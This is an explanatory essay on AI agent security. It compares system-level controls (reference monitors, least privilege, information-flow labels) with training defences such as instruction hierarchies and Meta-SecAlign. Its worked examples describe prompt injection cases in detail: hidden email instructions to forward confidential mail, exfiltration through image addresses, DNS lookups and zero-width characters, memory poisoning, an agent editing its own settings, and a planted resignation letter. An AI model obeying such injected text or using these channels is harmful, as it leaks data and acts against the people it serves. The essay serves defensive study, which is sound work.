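# Is AI security an infrastructure discipline or a machine learning question, and what expertise do organisations need?

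## What is being secured, and who could control it

AI security, for systems already in use, means keeping attackers from turning an organisation's AI models against it. The subject has grown since companies began deploying AI agents, in which a model pursues a task by using tools such as email, files, a browser or a command line. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent in *Trustworthy agents in practice* as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. An attacker who misleads an agent can make it take actions with whatever permissions it holds, while misleading a chatbot only produces bad text.

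Two groups can reduce the harm. Model developers, the companies that build the models, can train them to resist manipulation. Deployers, the organisations that use a model or agent with their own systems and data, can limit what it may access and do. Training is a job for machine learning researchers, while setting limits is mostly a job for IT and security staff. People in the field disagree about how much to rely on each approach, and the answer affects which vendors an organisation should choose and whom it should hire.

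### How the question arose

The problem predates chatbots. More than a decade ago, computer vision researchers found that small, deliberate changes to an image could make a classifier (a model that assigns labels) mislabel it. These images are called adversarial examples, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) still described them as an open problem. A classifier does little beyond assigning labels, so the people who trained it were the natural choice to fix it.

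Chatbots brought attacks written in plain language. Users talked models out of their rules with prompts such as "DAN", a role-play that got around ChatGPT's content filters. In 2022 the software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for an attack that places instructions in text the model reads, so that it acts for the attacker. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers often confuse this with jailbreaking, where users trick a model into saying something embarrassing, and so dismiss it as the model vendor's problem. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a 2023 demonstration in which Greshake and colleagues overrode a chatbot's rules with text hidden in a web page, which meant the attacker no longer had to be the user.

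Then companies gave the models tools. The damage an attack could do now depended on what someone other than the model developer had connected to the model, and it was no longer obvious who should fix the problem.

### One email, step by step

An outsider needs only an employee's email address to attack an assistant that reads that employee's incoming mail, searches the company's files and can send messages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse a similar assistant, which takes requests such as "What is the current status of Project A?"

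1. The attacker writes a plausible message, say a supplier's query about an invoice, and adds a passage that the employee will not see. The passage asks the assistant to find recent mail about a planned acquisition, forward it to an outside address, and leave all this out of its summary.
2. The mail server delivers the message. It carries no malware, so a conventional filter has little to catch.
3. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. Software around the model fetches the new messages and joins them, hidden passage included, to the employee's request and the vendor's standing instructions. The model receives one long text.
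4. The model ought to output a summary. If the injection works, it outputs a request to search the mailbox for the acquisition. The surrounding software runs the search, as it would any other, and adds the results to the text.
5. The model outputs another request, to send those messages to the attacker's address. The mail system accepts it, because the assistant uses the employee's account.
6. The employee reads a normal summary. The log shows an authorised message from a legitimate account.

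The model only produced text. Other software acted on that text by running the search and sending the email, without anyone stealing a password or exploiting a bug in the mail server. That software could have refused to run the search, to send the email, or to send it to an unfamiliar recipient.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the usual explanation of why a model follows injected instructions. SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the typed text as a command. A language model offers no equivalent guarantee. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks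 some of the text as instructions and the rest as material to work on. Developers can train a model to favour its user's instructions, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the problem completely, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase comes from "confused deputy", an older term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

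Attacks of this kind exist outside the laboratory, but there is little public evidence of harm from the two cases here. EchoLeak, the flaw named in Reddy and Gujral's title, would have let an attacker use one crafted email to extract internal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Security reported it privately in early 2025, Microsoft fixed it that May, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on real phishing emails that the security vendor Barracuda analysed. The senders combined a conventional lure for the human reader with hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. Attackers commonly hide such instructions in HTML comments, invisible text, encoded data or zero-width characters. Barracuda did not say how widespread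 the campaign was.

### The layers, and who controls each

The email assistant has five layers where somebody could intervene. The table describes the usual arrangement when a company buys the assistant as a finished service.

| Layer | Its part in the email assistant | Who normally builds it | Who configures and operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Takes in the assembled text and outputs a reply or a request to use a tool | The model developer | The vendor or a cloud provider runs it; the deployer can sometimes choose among models |
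| Guardrail | A classifier, usually itself a model, that tries to detect attacks in incoming text or harmful material in outputs | The model developer, a cloud platform or the assistant's vendor | The vendor runs it and may offer the deployer some settings |
| Harness | The software around the model, which manages its prompts, memory, tool calls and permissions | The assistant's vendor | The vendor runs it; the deployer sets business rules |
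| Tools | The connections that read mail, search files and send messages | The vendor or third parties | The deployer chooses which to connect; whoever hosts a tool runs it |
| Identity and network | The account the assistant uses, the permissions on that account, and the destinations its traffic can reach | Cloud and identity providers supply the machinery | The deployer's IT and security staff set permissions, and traffic rules on their own network |

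A company takes on more security duties as it builds more of the system itself. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry coalition for AI security, lists email assistants among the fully managed products, for which the provider is responsible for the application's design, its guardrails and the model. The customer is still responsible for data governance and configuration. On a managed platform, the customer designs the application and its safety systems. A company that runs an open model on rented servers is responsible for the guardrails and monitoring as well. Microsoft's general rule, in its guidance for cloud customers, is that whoever performs a task is responsible for its security. That rule does not establish whether the resulting division of duties is a good one.

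Customers who buy the finished product have few technical controls inside it. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install. Customers still choose what to connect to the product and with which permissions, and in the example those choices determine whether the hidden passage can do any damage.

### Reach, access and approval

A deployer can set limits on an assistant's reach, its access and the approval it needs. Reach is the data, tools and networks the assistant can get to. For example, it might be given one project folder or the whole file store, and mail from known contacts only or from anyone. Access is what it may do with the things in reach, and under whose authority. It might be allowed to read a mailbox but not delete from it, or to draft a message but not send it. Approval is a decision that a person or a separate mechanism must make before an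 action goes ahead. In its own apps, Anthropic lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an assistant can read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation.

It is easy to give an assistant too much access. The one that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe has the same privileges as its user, so it can send the stolen mail out at step 5. Under least privilege, an old security rule, each component gets only the permissions its task needs. David C passes on a stricter version for language models, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An outsider cannot search the company's mail, so an assistant that has just opened an outsider's email could not search it either, and the attack would end at step 4. But the same rule would stop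 the assistant from using the company's files to answer a customer's question, which is a good part of why a company would want one.

Reach, access and approval are system-level controls when something outside the model enforces them, whatever the model decides. Model-level robustness is how well the model resists attack as a result of its training. Testers express it as an attack success rate, which is either the share of attacks that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which the attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that controls on the environment set a hard boundary on what an agent can reach, while defences in the model shape only what it tends to do.

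In the email example, a robust model would usually ignore the hidden passage, and would do so for every customer without anyone configuring anything. Removing the permission to send stops the forwarded message every time, even after the model has gone along with the attacker, but only at the company where somebody removed it. (Some specialists go further and design the whole system as though the model were untrusted.)

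However, permissions do not stop an attack that uses only the access a legitimate task requires. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to answer the attacker's email with information from recent messages. The assistant needs permission to search and send, the recipient is the one the employee intended, and the employee reads the draft before approving it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the hidden passage could still make the assistant look up extra material and encode it in the reply with non-printing characters, which even a vigilant reader might miss. A filter could strip those characters if someone anticipated their use. Otherwise, the company is relying on the model not to follow the hidden passage.

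Guardrails are hard to place in this contrast. They run outside the main model, so engineers often count them as system controls. But a classifier can miss an attack just as the model can, and a new phrasing may get past both. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, therefore separates deterministic controls, such as a block on certain network destinations, from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers. This distinction seems more useful because it depends on how a control fails rather than where it runs.

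### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The email assistant has all three by design. It can search the mailbox and files, anyone can email it, and it can send messages.

Removing any one element prevents the theft. The Frontier Model Forum, which uses nearly the same email attack as an example, suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, limiting how much of the inbox the agent can see, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. Each restriction makes the agent less useful. A sales department, for example, loses much of the benefit if its assistant ignores mail from strangers.

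The outside channel is the easiest element to overlook. According to Willison, any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link can carry data out. Copilot could not send email on its own, so the EchoLeak attack made it put the data in the address of an image. When the user's software automatically fetched the image, the request carried the data out. An administrator who checked only for a "send" permission would have judged Copilot safe.

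The test also covers only data theft. Mascellino reports another of Barracuda's examples, in which hidden text in an invoice email instructed the summarising assistant to add a false priority item changing a supplier's payment details. That attack needs no outgoing channel, because the employee makes the payment. An attacker might also want the assistant to delete a warning or ask a colleague to approve something. An agent that lacks one element of the trifecta can still be vulnerable to all of these attacks.

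### Two meanings of "infrastructure"

Much of the disagreement over whether AI security is infrastructure work comes from different definitions of "infrastructure". In the narrow sense, it means hosting, cloud and network, which are the machines that run the model and the connections between them. Microsoft's guidance uses this sense, placing the infrastructure that runs the model in a "platform" layer and identity and access controls in a separate "usage" layer. CoSAI likewise separates computing infrastructure, for which the cloud provider is accountable, from identity and access management, for which the deploying organisation is accountable.

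The broad sense of "infrastructure" also covers identity, permissions and approval. The Frontier Model Forum's recommended "infrastructure-level" practices for deployers include least-privilege access and monitoring as well as sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what running code can affect. Approval fits the word "infrastructure" least well, since it is often an employee reading a message and clicking a button.

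The two meanings lead to different results in the email example. Even if the company has patched servers, encrypted connections and perfect separation between cloud customers, the assistant will still forward the mail, because every step is an operation the infrastructure is meant to carry out. A network rule against unknown web addresses would not stop it either, because the message leaves through the company's own mail server. (EchoLeak got past such a rule, Reddy and Gujral report, by routing its request through a Microsoft Teams address that the rule allowed.) If the company also controls which account the assistant uses, which messages it may search and who must approve an outside recipient, it can stop the theft without changing the model. The claim that AI security is infrastructure work is therefore weak in the narrow sense and much stronger in the broad one, where the work belongs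 less to the cloud team than to whoever administers accounts, permissions and approval rules.

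## The case for treating AI security as systems and infrastructure work

Operating systems run programs without trusting them. Android, for example, keeps a newly installed game out of other apps' files whether or not the game is malicious. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should likewise treat the model inside an AI agent as an untrusted component and use the software around it to enforce rules on its behaviour. This supports treating AI security as infrastructure work, if infrastructure includes permissions and approval.

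The fourteen authors work at Google, Meta, the AI security company Gray Swan AI and three universities, apart from Johann Rehberger, who publishes attacks on AI products on the blog Embrace the Red. They assume an attacker who controls some of the text an agent reads, such as a web page or document, and wants to steal data or trigger an action. They leave out models that deceive people with no outside attacker involved.

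Training still has a place in this view, but the paper argues that efforts to make models more robust need other defences alongside them, because attackers repeatedly evaded the defences researchers built into image classifiers and have kept succeeding against language models without much extra effort. An image classifier stood more or less alone, whereas an agent's model works through a harness, tools and accounts, and engineers can put a check at any of them.

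### A reference monitor for the email assistant

The standard security architecture has an untrusted part, which makes requests, and a trusted part, which decides whether to grant them. The trusted part, called the trusted computing base, consists of the code and data that must keep working correctly even during an attack. It includes a reference monitor, which checks each request against a written security policy and approves or refuses the request. Christodorescu and colleagues list five principles that make such a design secure. The email assistant example shows what each would involve.

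Least privilege provides most of the protection against the simple version of the attack. The employee has asked for a summary of the morning's mail, which requires only permission to read the messages that arrived this morning. When the hidden passage leads the model to request a search for the planned acquisition, the monitor refuses because no rule allows it. The monitor refuses the message to the attacker's address for the same reason, so the attacker gets nothing even though the model followed the hidden instructions.

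Complete mediation means that every request goes through the monitor. A check on the "send" function alone would miss an attack like EchoLeak, which sent data out in the address of an image. The monitor also has to cover images, links and anything else that contacts an outside server.

The trusted part must also resist tampering. If the assistant can edit the list of approved recipients, an attacker can use the hidden passage to tell it to add their address and then send the mail. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, had this kind of flaw. It could change its own settings file, so injected text could make it add commands to the list of those it ran without asking for permission.

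Secure information flow governs where data may go once the assistant has legitimately read it. It is meant for the harder version of the attack, in which the employee asks for a reply to the supplier based on recent messages, so the task requires both searching and sending. The software would label the acquisition messages "internal" and apply the same label to any text derived from them. The monitor would then block labelled text from going to an outside address, even in a reply the employee had requested.

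The last principle is to allow for human error. Users approve prompts they do not understand, administrators write lax policies, and developers leave bugs in the monitor. People stop reading prompts that appear all day, so it would make more sense to ask the employee to approve only rare and consequential steps, such as a first message to an unknown address, rather than every search.

The monitor's decision depends on the request and the policy, not on the wording of the attacker's email. A guardrail model also reads the attacker's text, so the wording can affect its decision. An earlier paper by the same group, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a probabilistic monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. An attacker can search for inputs in the remaining 1%.

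Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Two filters that each miss one attack in a hundred would together miss only one in ten thousand if their misses were independent. But Christodorescu and colleagues argue that models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same inputs, so the second filter adds little. They prefer to combine mechanisms that work differently, such as a sandbox and an information-flow tracker, so that an attacker has to defeat each in a different way.

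### Eleven attacks, and what the tally can show

As evidence, the group's 2025 paper examines eleven attacks on AI products and identifies the principles each one broke. One attack targeted the ChatGPT app for Mac, whose "Memories" feature stored facts about the user for later conversations. An attacker could put instructions in a document or website, and when ChatGPT processed it, it saved those instructions as memories. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image. The feature was supposed to hold the user's own preferences, but nothing kept an outsider's text out. The app could also contact any server at any time, even when the user's request didn't require it. The paper reports that the deployed fix checks which addresses ChatGPT may connect to, which makes this kind of theft harder.

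The other case concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its developers knew that shell commands could leak data and required a person's approval for many of them, but they allowed "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable, to run without approval. Before ping can contact a machine by name, the computer has to look up the name, and that lookup goes out over the network. Instructions hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent read secret keys and send them out as part of a name to look up. The approval system worked as configured, but it failed to stop this because its list of harmless commands wrongly included ping.

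The authors give their findings twice, in a summary table and in a description of each case, and the two do not quite match.

| Principle | Attacks that broke it, by the summary table | Attacks that broke it, by the case descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | 1 |

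The descriptions differ slightly from the summary table, but not enough to change the overall pattern. They add least privilege to the ChatGPT case, and complete mediation and tamper resistance to an attack on Cursor, a code editor that leaked secrets after reading a malicious ticket in an issue tracker. For an attack on ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent, they omit human error, which the table includes.

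How the paper assigns attacks to principles matters more. It defines secure information flow as keeping sensitive data away from untrusted places, but it also counts attacks in which untrusted instructions came in. Almost any prompt injection breaks a rule that covers both directions, so a score of eleven out of eleven is not surprising. Human error looks undercounted. The paper's definition includes an administrator's lax policy and a developer's mistake. That would seem to cover the "ping" entry and the Cursor attack, which worked only if a developer had turned off the approval step. The paper doesn't count either as human error in its table or descriptions, but it does count an attack called AI ClickFix, in which a web page deceived the agent rather than a person.

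The tally also doesn't measure how common each failure is. The paper uses eleven cases that its authors chose, and its references credit ten of them to Rehberger, so the sample follows one researcher's interests. Security researchers found these flaws in real products, and the paper does not count victims. It is also easier to name the rule that would have stopped an attack after learning how the attack worked. The exercise shows that the old principles describe the new attacks well. A stricter test would have engineers write a policy without knowing the attack, then check whether the policy blocked it and left the product useful.

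### The confusable deputy

David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes a large language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which gives a reason to doubt that better training will end the problem. The record of past attacks alone does not rule out such a fix.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because databases treat commands and values differently. Some processors similarly tag each region of memory by purpose and enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can mark the untrusted part of a prompt, which David C accepts makes attacks harder, but the model still has to interpret those marks as text.

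David C therefore prefers to compare prompt injection with the confused deputy, but argues that this comparison is also too optimistic. A print service is a confused deputy if it can read every file on a server and prints any file a user names, including files the user has no right to open. Its developer can fix this by making the service check the user's own permissions first. The fix works because the service can identify the user making the request. A model that has read ten emails and one request from its user cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in the emails, so it remains open to this kind of misuse however carefully someone builds it.

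If that is right, designers should plan for attacks that succeed. David C equates the possible damage with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the email assistant, that means whatever a stranger could do if they could search the company's mail and send messages. Effort should go mainly into fixed safeguards that limit the agent's actions, and less into filtering incoming text, because an attacker can rephrase a blocked sentence in endless ways. David C also warns buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. Logs are useful too, because an attacker will probably need several tries, and the failed tool calls may reveal the attack.

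Some risk remains after all this. David C concludes that if a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, the task "may not be a good use case for LLMs". In 2026 guidance quoted by the news site DIGIT, the NCSC says more bluntly that agents an organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" are not ready for deployment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would rule out the email assistant for most people who want one, because an ordinary work mailbox is full of sensitive material.

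David C fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which became common as databases spread through websites whose owners had done little about the risk. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations that lost data this way. Such breaches continued for about a decade before safer defaults made the attack rare.

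These sources overlap. David C thanks Rehberger for discussions on the post, and the NCSC co-wrote the international guidance. Their agreement is weaker support than if they had reached the same view independently.

### The argument, premise by premise

The whole case comes down to five premises.

1. An agent reads text that outsiders can write.
2. Nobody can guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in that text.
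3. The model does harm only through requests that other software carries out.
4. Software outside the model can check every such request against fixed rules.
5. Somebody can write rules that permit what the user wants and refuse what the attacker wants.

If all five hold, an organisation should base its security on the outside checks, and mostly needs people who can build and run them.

The first premise is true of any agent that reads incoming mail or browses the web. David C's argument about tokens supports the second well, though a system without a guarantee can still have a low attack success rate, which some organisations may find acceptable. Christodorescu and colleagues, however, note that small changes in a model's input can produce very different behaviour, and consider this intolerable where a mistake could delete or leak data.

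Barracuda's invoice email is an exception to the third premise, because the false payment details reach the employee in a summary. Showing a summary is the assistant's job, so it makes no forbidden request and a reference monitor would let the summary through. The company would then depend on the model to resist the attack or the employee to suspect it. The paper comes close to admitting this when it says that hostile data can corrupt an agent's work even if the agent never follows an outside instruction.

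The fourth premise runs into a problem called the semantic gap. Rules need to apply at a level where a request has a recognisable meaning. An operating system can control which program writes to which file, but it cannot distinguish a harmless web form from a payment. Some agents operate a computer through mouse clicks and keystrokes, and a rule such as "do not email outsiders" cannot be expressed in terms of clicks. Researchers have found partial solutions, such as ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents described in the 2025 paper. It applies its rules to the messages that the browser sends to websites, because those messages show what a series of clicks does.

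### Whether a policy can capture what the user meant

The fifth premise is the weakest, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that nobody has secured it. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's job changes with each user request. In the paper's example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for software projects, saying that the work is done. A proper policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in GitLab or in the user's other open sessions. When the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change. But the agent has already read a page that strangers can write on, so a policy derived from everything in its context may grant permissions an attacker wants. Clearing the context first would be safe, but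 the agent would lose track of its work.

A person or a program therefore has to translate ordinary language into formal rules. Christodorescu and colleagues say a correct translation must permit an action exactly when the user's words do, for every action the agent might request in every situation it could reach. No program can check this directly, because the user's words are ambiguous. For example, an instruction not to share sensitive data leaves "sensitive" undefined. Existing systems mostly leave the translation to a language model and do not verify the result, so the policy that the monitor enforces without exception may not be what the user intended.

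This weakens one of the paper's replies to critics who favour a more robust model. These critics complain that system-level methods require large changes to the architecture and make agents slower and less useful. The paper's answer is that perfect robustness is hard even to define, since the model would have to judge what the user really wanted. But whoever writes the policy has to make the same judgement. People can inspect the policy, and the attacker's text cannot influence it once it is fixed. These advantages are worth having, but they do not remove the need to judge what the user wants.

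Information flow has a similar difficulty. When a model reads text from several sources, nobody can yet say which source influenced which part of the output. The safe assumption is that the output inherits every label on every input:

label(output) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ … ∪ label(input *n*)

Once the email assistant has read forty messages, one of them about the acquisition, everything it writes counts as internal. The monitor would then stop it from telling the supplier that Tuesday at three is fine. Specialists call this label explosion. A way to remove labels safely would help, but the paper describes that as a problem open for nearly two decades. The principle appears in all eleven of the paper's cases, but current methods cannot enforce it without blocking a good deal of legitimate work.

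Two other works largely agree with this diagnosis but question whether familiar controls go far enough. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware-based protection for agents, argues that agent security differs from cloud security. In a cloud service, one program calls another through a defined interface, with credentials that limit what it may do. An agent's real authority is spread through its plain-language instructions and conversation. When one agent passes a task to a second, and the second to a tool, each can alter what the user asked for. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) also treats the subject as a systems problem but objects to checking actions one at a time, since security depends on how an agent behaves over a sequence of steps. That objection applies to a simple list of permitted actions but has less force against information-flow tracking, which carries forward a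 record of earlier steps.

### How much of this existing security teams can do

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners draw the organisational conclusion most plainly. They want AI security handled within existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, on the ground that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. One of their scenarios is a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the company reviewed only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments, while the logs show a trusted agent at work. Any experienced administrator would recognise the mistakes. In interim advice from August 2026, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* summarises, the NCSC recommends equally familiar measures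 for riskier deployments. Each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials, and its network connections should be off by default. (The NCSC also warns that an agent may find weaknesses in the controls that are supposed to hold it.)

Several of the eleven attacks support this conclusion because the specific vulnerability had an ordinary fix. Sourcegraph could have made Amp's settings file read-only to the agent. Restricting "ping" to approved destinations would have stopped the leak in Claude Code, and strictly separating uploaded files from web code would have prevented an account takeover on the DeepSeek platform. An engineer could make any of these changes without knowing how models learn, though in most cases the engineer would have to work for the product's vendor, because customers cannot change that layer.

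The paper offers no ready fix for the attack on ChatGPT Operator. A malicious page led the agent to another site where the user was already logged in, then had it copy personal details from that site and paste them into a form the attacker controlled. A browsing agent must be able to perform each of these steps. The paper rejects asking the user to confirm every move, because the user may lack the expertise or patience to do so. It favours a sandbox or information-flow controls, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build these properly for a language model. Its suggestions for research include removing one input at a time to see whether the model's next action changes, and tracing how information moves through the model's internals. That work would need machine learning researchers, even though its product would be a better access control.

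## The case for treating AI security as a machine learning question

The attack on ChatGPT Operator used only steps that any browsing agent must be able to take. People who see AI security as a machine learning question consider such cases typical. They believe a model follows planted instructions because of how it processes text, and that only those who train the model can change this. Controls outside the model can reduce the damage, but an agent needs permissions to be useful enough to deploy, and an attacker who misleads the agent can misuse them.

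Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, trace prompt injection to the old engineering mistake of sending commands and data through one channel. Early payphones signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2600 Hz tone down the line that carried the conversation. Callers could imitate the tone with a toy whistle from a cereal box and phone for free, until telephone companies moved the signals to a separate channel. A language model likewise receives commands and data as a single string. Chen and colleagues propose separate inputs for the instruction and the data, but this only helps if the model is trained to treat the two differently.

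Supporters of this view also object to relying on system-level defences. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that these defences often need substantial engineering and may not transfer between environments.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) illustrates the point about permissions. Atlas is a browser whose agent clicks and types in the user's accounts, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agent's generality makes it useful but also broadens the risk. In one test, an email planted in the user's inbox told the agent to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email while working on the request and resigned on the user's behalf. A policy written for that request could have blocked the letter, but a general permission to send mail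 to colleagues would have allowed it.

### A permitted action on a false premise

The resignation letter was unrelated to what the user wanted. An attack is harder to stop when the agent does exactly what the user asked but relies on false information.

Suppose the employee in the email example asks the assistant to send the accounts department every invoice that purchasing has confirmed. The attacker sends an invoice for goods nobody ordered, with a forged exchange below it in which a purchasing manager confirms delivery. The assistant forwards the invoice with a note saying purchasing has confirmed it.

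This passes every access check. The task requires the assistant to read the inbox and send messages. The accounts department is an approved recipient, and nothing confidential leaves the company. If the software asks the employee to approve the message, it looks like the one they requested. These controls all work correctly, but none checks whether purchasing confirmed the invoice. A stricter rule could keep all text written by outsiders away from the accounts department, but it would also block genuine invoices.

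*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack data-flow manipulation. Injected text corrupts the data an agent relies on, and therefore the details it gives its tools. In control-flow manipulation, the text makes the agent use a tool it should not use. Permissions are better suited to stopping control-flow manipulation.

The invoice example shows a limit of access control, but it is weaker evidence for training than it appears. Most of the training methods described below teach a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. If the attacker's email said "treat this invoice as confirmed", a well-trained model might ignore it. But a forged confirmation contains no such instruction, and the employee did ask the assistant to forward the invoice. To catch the fraud, the assistant would have to check whether the confirmation was genuine by looking for the purchasing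 manager's original message. A more capable model might do that, but so would an accounts department catch the fraud by matching invoices against purchase orders.

### Instruction hierarchies and separate channels

Developers first need to decide whose instructions a model should follow. Wallace and colleagues proposed an "instruction hierarchy" in 2024, and OpenAI adopted it. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which system messages have the highest priority, followed by messages from the application's developer, the user and then tools. An email that the assistant fetches is a tool result, so it has the lowest priority.

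The rule starts with every possible response and goes through the roles in order of priority:

B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i), if at least one response remains; otherwise B(i) = B(i−1)

C(i) is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from role *i*, and B(i) is the set of responses left after applying them. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model should disregard the user's request.

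Taken literally, this rule does not cover instructions that are compatible with each other. An assistant could follow both "summarise my mail" and "forward the messages about the acquisition". It would disregard the hidden passage only if a higher-priority message forbids acting on instructions in emails, or if the model has been trained to treat tool results purely as information.

StruQ was an early attempt to teach that distinction. Its software places reserved markers between the instruction and the data, and removes any imitation markers from the data. Chen, Piet and colleagues then fine-tune the model, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Some examples have an extra instruction in the data, which the model is trained to ignore. The method depends partly on conventional security engineering, because an attacker could forge the markers if the software didn't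 filter the data.

StruQ trains the model only towards the right answer. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that the model should also learn what a wrong answer looks like, so they show it both a right and a wrong answer and train it to prefer the right one.

### Meta-SecAlign, from training data to results

SecAlign worked well on small models but made a larger one much worse at completing tasks. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With no attack, the original model completed 59.8% of the tasks and the SecAlign version only 6.2%. One cause was that SecAlign always put its simulated attacks at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often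 the user's request, and the model sometimes gave no response to it.

Meta-SecAlign varies the position of the attack and builds its training data as follows:

1. Take an ordinary exercise from a public dataset, such as the instruction "Given a dish name, provide a recipe" with "Omelette" as the data.
2. Take an instruction from another exercise, such as "What are the origins of yoga?", and insert it into the data. It goes at the beginning in 45% of examples and at the end in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, it follows a fake answer that makes the first task look finished.
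3. Give the original model the recipe exercise without the injection, and save its answer as the preferred response.
4. Give it the yoga question alone, and save that answer as the rejected response.

Nobody has to label examples by hand, and the injected requests are harmless. Using the model's own answers also avoids training it to imitate another model's style, a problem that had made SecAlign less useful.

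The training objective is direct preference optimisation, a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one response over another. For an input *x* that contains an injection, training tries to minimise:

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(good | x) / π₀(good | x)] − β · log[π(bad | x) / π₀(bad | x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the probability from the original model. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good response and cuts the probability of the bad one to a tenth of its original value, the loss falls to about 0.55 when β is 0.1. The objective makes the bad response less likely but never impossible.

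On AgentDojo, the attack success rate for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. The model had trained only on general exercises like the omelette one, so the resistance carried over to tasks that used tools. Task completion without attacks rose to 84.5%, but that gain seems specific to this model, since the same training lowered completion by one or two percentage points on three others. In a separate test, an attack that used the model's internal weights to search for an effective string still succeeded 47.1% of the time, and Chen and colleagues say they have not solved prompt injection. Their method also depends on the surrounding software to label correctly which text to trust.

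### Training against an attacker that adapts

The attacks in Meta-SecAlign's training data are fixed before training starts, but a real attacker can keep rewording an attack until it works. Developers therefore also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training reinforces those that earn a reward.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack its Atlas browser agent. The attacking model proposes a prompt injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its full reasoning. The attacking model then revises the injection several times before settling on a final version. This model found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports, and OpenAI trained the agent against the attacks that worked. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, also described machine learning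 as part of its defence, telling users that it was "investing heavily in automated red teaming, reinforcement learning, and rapid response loops" (Fortune, 2025).

This kind of training can teach a model to refuse everything, because that also defeats every attack. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini against a live attacking model but included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones, and counted refusing them as a failure. Without those requests in training, the model's average helpfulness score was 0.613 instead of 0.773. They also used simple tasks that a short program could grade, so that the model could not earn rewards by fooling another model acting as judge.

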